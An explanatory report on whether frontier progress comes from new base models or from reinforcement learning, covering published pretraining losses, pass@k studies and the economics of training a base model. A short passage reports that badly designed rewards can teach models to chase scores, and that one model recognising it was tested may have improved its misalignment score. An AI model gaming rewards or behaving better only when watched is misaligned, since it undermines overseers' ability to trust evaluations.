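| Problems used for training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
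| Easy and hard | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems alone was the only choice that increased coverage on any of the tests, and the gains were about a point or less. With four times as much of this training, the model solved more of the problems it previously couldn't solve at all, but it stopped solving easier ones, so its overall coverage fell. When easy problems were mixed in, the model improved mainly on those.

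The digit experiment is the better evidence for starting over, because it includes a network with random weights. The same comparison is impractical for mathematics, because a language model with random weights would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. Nguyen and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning changed models' internal representations much more than reinforcement learning did. Early habits may therefore be easier to change with worked examples than with rewards.

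### Training in stages or all at once

If early training has lasting effects, developers might do better to introduce every kind of training early. Song, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) by mixing stages that developers normally keep apart. Their method treats reinforcement learning as another source of text to predict. The model attempts a problem several times, and the training program keeps only the correct attempts, giving more weight to those on difficult problems. If two of eight attempts succeed, each gets a weight of 4. The program can then put these attempts in the same batch as web pages or worked examples and train on everything with the same loss.

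The researchers trained models with 124 million weights from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text and on worked solutions to logic puzzles. In the staged version, the model trained on the general text first, then on the solutions, and then on puzzles with reinforcement learning. The unified version mixed solutions into the last part of pretraining and still included some during reinforcement learning.

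With total computation held equal, including pretraining, unified training gave higher accuracy than staged training at the larger budgets and the very smallest, but lower accuracy in between. On puzzles larger than any in the training data, unified training did better at almost every budget. Before reinforcement learning, the unified models also did about as well on general tests as a model trained only on general text, while even the staged model that forgot least did worse.

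These results favour training from scratch because a company that wants its own material included in pretraining has to pretrain a model itself. The owner of a base model has the same problem when it wants to add a skill that nobody planned for.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that including specialist data in pretraining gave benefits that replay during later training couldn't reproduce, especially when the general data contained little from the specialist field.

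But an existing model can get some of the benefits of unified training. Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 760-million-weight base model on mathematics, with general material making up as much as 5% of the tokens. They then gave these models and a conventionally staged one the same reinforcement learning on programming. The models trained on the mixture started out worse at programming than the conventionally staged one but ended up more accurate, and the one with the most general material did best.

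The case for starting over therefore depends on whether the extra benefit of mixing from the beginning is worth the cost of pretraining. Song and colleagues didn't measure this, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones. They also acknowledge that adapting a finished model to a new task will still require a separate stage of training.

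## How much of recent frontier progress came from new base models?

Most experiments on repeated training use small models, so they can't show how far a leading company can push one base model before it needs another. Figures published in late 2026 are more direct evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

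Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing how to slow AI development. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to push the loss below certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in using the loss this way. The loss figures also help distinguish gains due to better base models from gains due to post-training, because the loss describes a base model before reinforcement learning. If the loss stays the same from one model to the next but the finished model gets much better, most of the improvement must have come from something other than a better base model.

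### What the two companies measured

OpenAI measured its base models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, has a loss of 0.761. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, so predicting a token of this code is, on average, about as hard for Astra as choosing between two equally likely options.

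Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor. A program can use a model's predictions to store each token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so a token with a probability of one in eight takes three bits. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to 1.30 bits per token, and Astra's loss corresponds to 1.10 bits. Astra could therefore compress the same code into a file about 16% smaller than GPT-4o could.

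Anthropic's losses are much lower, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. But the two companies used different test text, so the lower losses don't show that Anthropic's base models are better. Their tokenizers can also affect the losses, which are averages per token. Suppose two models give the same page of code the same total probability, and each model's token losses add up to 800. If one tokenizer splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, the models' average losses are 0.8 and 1.0, though they predicted the page equally well.

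Even comparisons within one company need care. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer uses fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's base could be a bigger improvement on GPT-4's than it appears on the chart. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test sample is small. A company can also lower its loss on code by putting more code into pretraining, which helps less with other subjects.

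### Large gains with almost the same loss

Kaplan measured the finished models' capabilities with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, publishes its own scores. The best of these scores has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

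The table combines these public scores with the figures from Kaplan's charts, as given by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Loss of its base | Score on Anthropic's index | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
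| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points on Anthropic's index and 18 on Epoch AI's, while the loss hardly changed. Anthropic's models gained between 10 and 12 points in eight months with no change in loss. The two indexes share a method, so they aren't fully independent, but they show gains of similar size.

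An equal loss is consistent with SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI built both o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base, but doesn't prove it. Until these figures appeared, the evidence for that claim was mostly SemiAnalysis's own reporting.

GPT-4.5 shows that post-training can outweigh a better base model. Its loss was clearly lower than o3's, but it scored about ten points less. That gap is too large to be test noise, since Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the two models don't overlap. GPT-4.5 still scored about nine points higher than GPT-4o, and neither had reasoning training. Some of that gain may have come from nine months of other improvements, but a better base probably helped.

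The same pattern continued well after o3. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over that time, their score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, released 14 months earlier, but scored 21 points higher.

Part of these gains comes from letting models write out long reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use that reasoning well, but the customer or the company has to pay for the extra tokens each time. The loss doesn't reflect this reasoning at all, because it measures only how well the model predicts existing text.

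### Better bases in 2026

OpenAI's base models then began to improve quickly. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the losses of its public models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten. A model that OpenAI had not released by November had a loss of 0.732, even lower than Astra's.

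Loss also fell faster for Anthropic's models in 2026, though the change was less abrupt because its base models had been improving more steadily before. Loss was 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The unreleased model also had Anthropic's highest score on the index, 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

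OpenAI may have been catching up after a delay rather than using a faster way to improve base models, as the pseudonymous writer gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied what it had learned in the meantime and used computing power that it had been unable to put into pretraining. The loss would then drop quickly for a while without setting a new long-term pace. gw treats this as the default explanation unless there is a better one, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

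If OpenAI relied on post-training partly because its attempts at a better base model had not worked, the flat years before 2026 are weaker evidence that leading companies don't need new base models.

We also can't infer from a lower loss whether a company started from random weights. Anthropic or OpenAI could have continued pretraining an older base, as Moonshot did when it turned K2 into K2.5. The figures are evidence that frontier companies still invest in better base models, but not that they train each one from scratch. That investment continues, although 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next frontier model.

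### What did the better bases add?

The fairest comparison would give several base models the same post-training. Anthropic came fairly close with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which went into post-training as part of the same group. Fable 5.2 had the lower loss, at 0.237 compared with 0.243, and scored two points higher. But an unreleased model from August 2026, with a loss of 0.238, scored 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.2 and also lower than Opus 5.5, which had a worse base. So even with recent models, differences in post-training can affect scores more than differences between bases.

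METR found no change of pace in Epoch AI's index, or in a similar index of its own, to match the sudden drop in OpenAI's loss. If better base models were adding to steady gains from post-training, overall progress should have sped up in 2026. OpenAI's public scores didn't rise faster either. They rose about 15 points a year from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and about 13 points a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

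METR researchers suggested a reason in a December 2026 note that Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. Better use of tokens can raise test scores while the loss stays nearly the same, and OpenAI's models have combined the two strengths in different proportions. If this explanation is right, gains from reasoning may have slowed just as base models started to improve again. METR offers it only as a hypothesis.

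Extrapolating from loss doesn't reliably separate the points gained from better base models from those gained through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. Astra's loss was 0.143 lower than GPT-4o's, about five times as large a drop, so at the same rate its better base would account for about 51 points. But Astra scored only 49 points higher than GPT-4o in total, which would make reinforcement learning's contribution negative, even though it had apparently already added 22 points by the time of o3.

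So either a given drop in loss now adds fewer points than it did in 2025, or the gains from better base models and from reinforcement learning overlap. The two may also depend on each other. In Cursor's test with a Qwen model, a lower loss before reinforcement learning led to higher rewards after it. If that is also true at the frontier, part of every gain from reinforcement learning comes from the base model, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

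Anthropic's recent progress is just as hard to divide between new base models and reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the LessWrong user nostalgebraist observes that the pace at which each company's scores improved roughly doubled once, in 2024 for OpenAI, when it introduced reasoning models, and in late 2025 for Anthropic. Large-scale reinforcement learning might therefore have sped up Anthropic's progress as it did OpenAI's, a year later. But the loss of Anthropic's models fell by about a tenth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, so better base models could also explain some of the acceleration.

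### Is the base where the intelligence comes from?

Pachocki argues that AI developers' many other methods are "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of text. He says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Raschka (2026) similarly argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model its knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply what it knows.

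The mathematics results fit this account, but Astra also benefited from two years of progress in reinforcement learning. Applying GPT-4o's post-training to Astra's base model would be a better test, but nobody outside OpenAI can run it.

Kaplan accepts that the loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it doesn't measure what large-scale reinforcement learning adds. A limit just below o3's loss of 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

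He also objects that companies could easily make their loss look worse. According to 机器之心, he mentions changing how the learning rate falls late in pretraining, or training on additional objectives, which could raise the measured loss without making the finished model any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the extreme case of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give tokens containing that letter a probability of zero, so a single one in the test text would make its loss infinite. If two base models can differ in loss and end up equally good after post-training, a small drop in loss isn't good evidence that a base model has improved in a way that matters.

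Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. Larger base models, he suggests, learn good behaviour more reliably from the same training. Four models that went through post-training together support this. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, they scored as follows:

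| Model, from smallest base to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

If this holds up, a better base model contributes something that a capability index doesn't measure, and companies would have a reason to train new base models even if more reinforcement learning could match their test scores. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize that it was being tested, which may have improved its behavior.

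Larsen and colleagues are less sure that developers still need better base models. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then probably build even more capable systems. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result. Progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 gives it some support, but it assumes that reinforcement learning can keep extending a model's abilities beyond those of its base, and researchers disagree about that.

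### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things its base could already do occasionally, the base limits how far the model can improve, and developers will eventually need a new base. If reinforcement learning can teach entirely new abilities, that limit may be far off or may not exist.

Researchers usually test this with pass@*k*, another name for coverage: the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they generate *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the correct ones, *c*. The chance that a random selection of *k* of those attempts includes a correct one is

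pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and *k* = 5, this is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@*k*. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves both more than 99% of the time, while the trained model can solve only the first.

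In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but with many attempts the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The researchers concluded that the training mostly made the models better at finding solutions that their bases could already produce.

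Lucky guesses could account for some of the base models' success. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test AI, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64% chance of including the right answer. But guessing can't easily explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass tests. Yue and colleagues also checked some of the mathematical reasoning by hand.

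A group at Nvidia replied later that year, in *ProRL*, that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. The group trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original never solved, however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original model was weak. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already strong, pass@*k* stayed the same or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

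Cursor's results with Composer 2 agree with ProRL's and come from a far larger model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that both the average result and the best of several attempts improved throughout reinforcement learning on coding tasks kept out of training. The team concluded that, in its setting, the training increased the range of problems the model could solve with repeated attempts, rather than only shifting probability between solutions the model already had.

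This is good evidence that the trade-off isn't inevitable, but it doesn't settle the argument. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the versions trained with reinforcement learning, and an increase in the best of a few attempts doesn't rule out the same thing happening here. Composer 2 also started from a model that had already been through Moonshot's post-training and Cursor's continued pretraining, and ProRL started from one that had learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek R1. In both cases, some of what reinforcement learning seemed to add could have come from these earlier stages.

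More recent results suggest that the choice of problems matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues found that training only on hard mathematics problems expanded coverage on some tests, while training on easy ones shrank it. But the expansion was very small compared with the gains in average score that companies get from reinforcement learning.

The length of the task probably matters too. A language model gives almost every possible text some small probability, so a base model could in principle already write nearly anything, but it might need too many attempts to be practical. For example, if a coding job has 50 steps that all have to be right, a base model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete the job about once in 70,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raised the success rate for each step to 98%, the model would complete the job 36% of the time.

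This may be why experiments on short mathematics problems and long coding tasks seem to disagree. Short problems have few steps to combine, and a base model can often find the answer within a few hundred attempts. In long tasks, making known steps more reliable can produce what looks like a new ability and may be just as useful to customers. Greater reliability doesn't help with a step that the base model almost never gets right because it lacks the knowledge. In that case, the developer needs more pretraining or a teacher model that already has the knowledge.

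### How far has a fixed base gone?

OpenAI's series from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 is the longest on record of frontier models built on roughly the same base model. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose by about 25 points in 19 months, while the base model's loss changed little. At the rate of progress for models without reasoning training, the same gain would have taken about four years. OpenAI may have updated the base model during that time in ways that hardly affected its loss.

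OpenAI's later move to better base models doesn't show that the old one couldn't be improved further. A company will switch when pretraining becomes the cheaper way to get the next improvement, which could happen long before post-training stops working.

To show that a base model had reached its limit, a developer would have to keep increasing the reinforcement learning on it, with new and harder problems, until the finished model stopped improving. The same training would also have to keep improving a model with a newer base, because otherwise the problems or the rewards might be at fault. Pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, would give an earlier warning. As the base approached its limit, the model's average success rate would catch up with its pass@*k* for hundreds of attempts, which would itself stop rising. A list of released models can't show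 any of this, because the base, the post-training and the amount of computation all change from one release to the next.

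## When does it pay to train a base model?

A company that could adapt an existing model should train its own base model only if the new one saves or earns more than it costs. Most of the spending comes before the final training run, which produces the released weights, so the figure people usually give, the price of that run alone, understates the cost. The finished base model also loses value quickly.

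### What the final run leaves out

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates how much of three companies' research computing went into final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese AI companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
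|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares include post-training, so pretraining alone took even less. The rest of the money paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released. Experiments are expensive partly because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so teams have to repeat promising tests at larger sizes. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the innovations that took significant computing power to develop, the amount needed doubled every year.

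A company that follows the leaders can skip much of this work. It can read about the changes that succeeded, train on text from a stronger model, or study how that model behaves. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because the company can concentrate on achieving it. Followers should therefore spend a larger share of their computing budget on final runs.

MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Excluding their training runs lowers the share to about 12%, though this is an underestimate because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the research behind those models. They call the evidence inconclusive. They also point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

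Company-wide figures include research for future models, so they overstate the cost of one base model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final training run. For the four models they studied in detail, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost. By these figures, a base model with a $10 million final run would cost about $17 million to $78 million in total.

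Buying chips takes far more money up front than renting them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million, but they attribute only $40 million, including energy, to the final training run, because OpenAI could keep using the chips afterwards. A company that needs only one base model would normally rent.

### How fast are the largest runs getting more expensive?

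Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of the final training run grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 for the ten models that had used the most computation at any given time. If that continued, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

More recent growth has been slower. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's estimates to show that costs rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. At 2.4-fold a year, they would have risen about eighteenfold. But Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models, and companies keep most cost-related figures secret, so it may have missed more expensive runs.

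Companies' total spending on computing has grown faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with growth of fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. These totals also include the cost of running models for customers.

### How fast does an old base become cheap to match?

While the largest runs get more expensive, better methods and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach any given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They related each model's capability score, *C*, to its training compute, *F*:

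C = k × log F + b

Here *k* measures how much more computation helps, and *b* measures how good the training methods are. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues compared different sizes of Meta's Llama models within each of three generations, since models of the same generation shared the same methods and data. This gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

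e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain. The yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on which Llama generation *k* comes from. The calculation also assumes that better methods help small and large models equally.

Other estimates differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several between about threefold and fourfold a year. MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks specifically at how quickly the training compute needed to match an older model falls. Its analysis gives 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it averages results across capability levels. The paper's forecast for the coming year is about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

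Better methods also help explain how Anthropic trained strong models with less computation than outsiders had assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms.

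backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. At the speed and price of the Olmo 3 run, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $220 million, and newer chips would make it cheaper. By the earlier estimates, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, so heavily adapting an open model can take a similar amount of computation to training some frontier models.

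### What is a $100 million base worth a year later?

One measure of a base model's value is what it would cost someone else to train an equally good one, since nobody would pay more than that for a copy. Suppose a company spends $100 million on computation to train a base model. If the computation needed to train an equally good one then falls sixfold each year, a rival could match it for about $17 million after one year and about $2.8 million after two.

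| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Cost to match after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | $40 million | $16 million |
| 6-fold | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| 20-fold | $5 million | $0.25 million |

Cheaper hardware reduces these amounts further. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year, which would lower the figures in the middle row to roughly $12 million and $1.5 million.

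The sixfold rate probably overstates how quickly a base model loses value. Ho and colleagues measured finished models, so their estimate includes progress in post-training. The owner of an old base model can apply that progress to it, as OpenAI apparently did when it turned GPT-4o into o1 and o3.

The 2.5-fold rate comes from research on pretraining alone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, cites an estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. The paper also mentions an argument that the 22,000-fold total is around ten times too high, because companies tended to adopt better methods and larger budgets at the same time. Correcting for this would lower the rate to about twofold a year.

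Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gains depend on scale. At small scales, they could account for less than a 100-fold improvement over the whole period, or about 1.5-fold a year. The cost of matching a small specialist base model may therefore fall by a smaller percentage each year than the cost of matching a frontier one.

All these amounts leave out the rival's staff, data and experiments. But if another developer publishes equally good weights, the rival can match the base for almost nothing. Open models trail closed ones by only months, so a company usually has little time to earn back what it spent. The base can still be useful after that, but it no longer gives its owner an advantage over anyone willing to download a substitute.

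### A simple rule

A company should train its own base if

C < L × (S + R) + V

*C* is the full cost of the base model, including experiments and staff. *L* is its useful life in years, until a better base model is available for little or no money. *S* is the yearly saving, and *R* is the extra yearly revenue after the costs of earning it. *V* is the value of not depending on a supplier. The rule omits the cost of post-training if the company would do the same amount whether or not it trained its own base model.

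The company must measure *S* and *R* against the best model it could get by adapting someone else's. If it compares its own base model with an old or badly adapted model, training will look more profitable than it is.

*V*, the value of independence, works like insurance. If a company has a 10% chance of a supply problem that would cost it $100 million, independence is worth about $10 million. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using those weights, subject to their licence, so the main danger is that the supplier stops publishing new versions.

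The cost of running a model accounts for much of *S*. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as pretraining it, so the two totals are equal once the model has handled three times as many tokens for customers as it saw in pretraining. For a model like Olmo 3, that would be about 16.5 trillion tokens. A company that needs only certain abilities may be able to train a model with half as many active weights, which would roughly halve the computation for each request. But pruning and distillation can also produce small models, so only the saving beyond what they offer counts towards *S*.

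The value of this saving depends on how much the company runs its models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $38 million on running its models in the first nine months of 2025, so halving the running costs would have saved only $19 million. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on running models in 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI derived from press reports and considers somewhat speculative. A base model that was 10% cheaper to run would have saved Anthropic about $270 million, which is more than 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at Olmo 3's price per FLOP.

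Prices for a fixed level of ability also fall quickly. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, puts the August 2026 price at about a thirtieth of the price a year earlier. A saving based on this year's running costs may therefore be much smaller next year, unless the company's usage grows very quickly.

### Two worked cases

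Suppose a software company has a coding assistant with millions of users, and a legal publisher has a research tool for a few thousand lawyers. All the inputs in the table are illustrative, but the shares for experiments and staff fall within the ranges that Cottier and colleagues found.

| | Coding assistant | Legal research tool |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $30 million | $5 million |
| Experiments | $40 million | $7 million |
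| Staff | $30 million | $8 million |
| **Full cost (*C*)** | **$100 million** | **$20 million** |
| Yearly cost of running the best adapted model | $150 million | $4 million |
| Yearly saving if its own model costs half as much to run (*S*) | $75 million | $2 million |
| Extra yearly revenue after costs (*R*) | $20 million | $3 million |
| Useful life (*L*) | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Value of independence (*V*) | $10 million | $2 million |
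| **Benefit: *L* × (*S* + *R*) + *V*** | **$152.5 million** | **$9.5 million** |

The software company gains $52.5 million by training its own base model, and the publisher loses $10.5 million. With everything else unchanged, the publisher would break even if its running costs were $18 million a year, more than four times its actual costs.

The software company's result is uncertain. If an equally good free base model appeared after 11 months, the benefit would no longer cover the cost. Large training projects can also fail. If this one had a one-in-three chance of producing nothing usable, the expected benefit would fall to about $102 million, barely more than the cost.

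A company could also wait, because the same base should be cheaper to train next year. If the computation needed fell sixfold, the software company would save about $58 million on its final run and experiments. But it would give up $95 million in savings and extra revenue during that year, so it should train now. The publisher has less to lose by waiting, and its full cost would fall to about $10 million, close to the benefit in the table. But the free models would probably have improved by then too, so a new base would bring in less extra revenue.

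For a company at the frontier, *R* matters most. Its customers pay for abilities that they can't get elsewhere, and no published model would let it keep its lead. That can justify a very expensive base model, but only if revenue keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, nearly as much as its revenue of $4.5 billion. Anthropic has since raised money for more, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

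### Dividing the revenue

If most companies follow the rule and adapt, somebody else has to pay for the bases. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, analyse this as a game between a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for one field. The game has three steps:

1. The two companies agree on how to divide the revenue. The generalist will get a share δ and the specialist will get 1 − δ.
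2. The generalist pays to build the technology up to performance α₀.
3. The specialist pays to improve it from α₀ to α₁, and they divide the revenue from the finished product.

In the simplest version, revenue equals α₁. Reaching α₀ costs the generalist c₀ × α₀², and the improvement costs the specialist c₁ × (α₁ − α₀)². Because of the squares, each further step costs more than the last, and each company stops when another step would cost more than its share of the added revenue. This gives

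α₀ = δ / (2c₀)

α₁ − α₀ = (1 − δ) / (2c₁)

So a company with a larger share invests more.

Suppose performance and money are both measured in millions of dollars, *c₀* is 1/36 and *c₁* is 1/72, so improvements cost the specialist half as much as they cost the generalist. If the generalist takes all the revenue, it raises the technology's performance to 18 and the specialist adds nothing. The generalist spends $9 million and makes a profit of $9 million.

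If the generalist takes two-thirds instead, it builds only to 12, but the specialist adds another 12, and revenue rises to $24 million. The generalist receives $16 million and spends $4 million, leaving a profit of $12 million, while the specialist's profit is $6 million. A generalist that could set the terms would therefore still choose to share the revenue. It would keep all of it only if the specialist's costs were at least as high as its own.

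Usually neither company can set the terms alone. The specialist can refuse the deal, and if it is the only customer, that leaves the generalist with no product to sell. Laufer and colleagues compare several standard ways of settling the bargain, including one that makes the worse-off company as well off as possible. Most of them give both companies a share of the revenue, even when one company's costs are far higher than the other's.

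When many specialists use the same base, the generalist pays for it once and collects from all of them. In the example, ten specialists that each gave up a fifteenth of their revenue would give the generalist the same incentive to invest as a single specialist that gave up two-thirds. A base with many paying users can therefore be worth building even if each pays little.

Laufer and colleagues sort specialists into three types. "Contributors" improve the technology before selling it, "free-riders" sell it unchanged, and "abstainers" don't use it. A specialist contributes if the first small improvement would add more to its share of the revenue than the improvement costs. But even free-riders in this game pay the generalist its agreed share, so they aren't the main problem for a developer that publishes its weights.

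### The problem with free weights

Publishing weights without charging for them sets δ to zero. The formula then gives α₀ = 0, because a generalist that earns nothing from the base has no reason to build one. Laufer and colleagues don't model open weights, and the simple version of their model is unrealistic here because it assumes that an improvement costs the specialist the same amount wherever it starts. Under that assumption the specialist could build the whole product alone, but in reality most specialists can't afford to replace a good base.

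Suppose a base model costs $100 million to train and is worth $3 million to each of 100 companies. Together they would gain $300 million, so the model is worth training. But no company would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay, since it could download the model either way. This free-rider problem is common with things that anyone can use once they exist.

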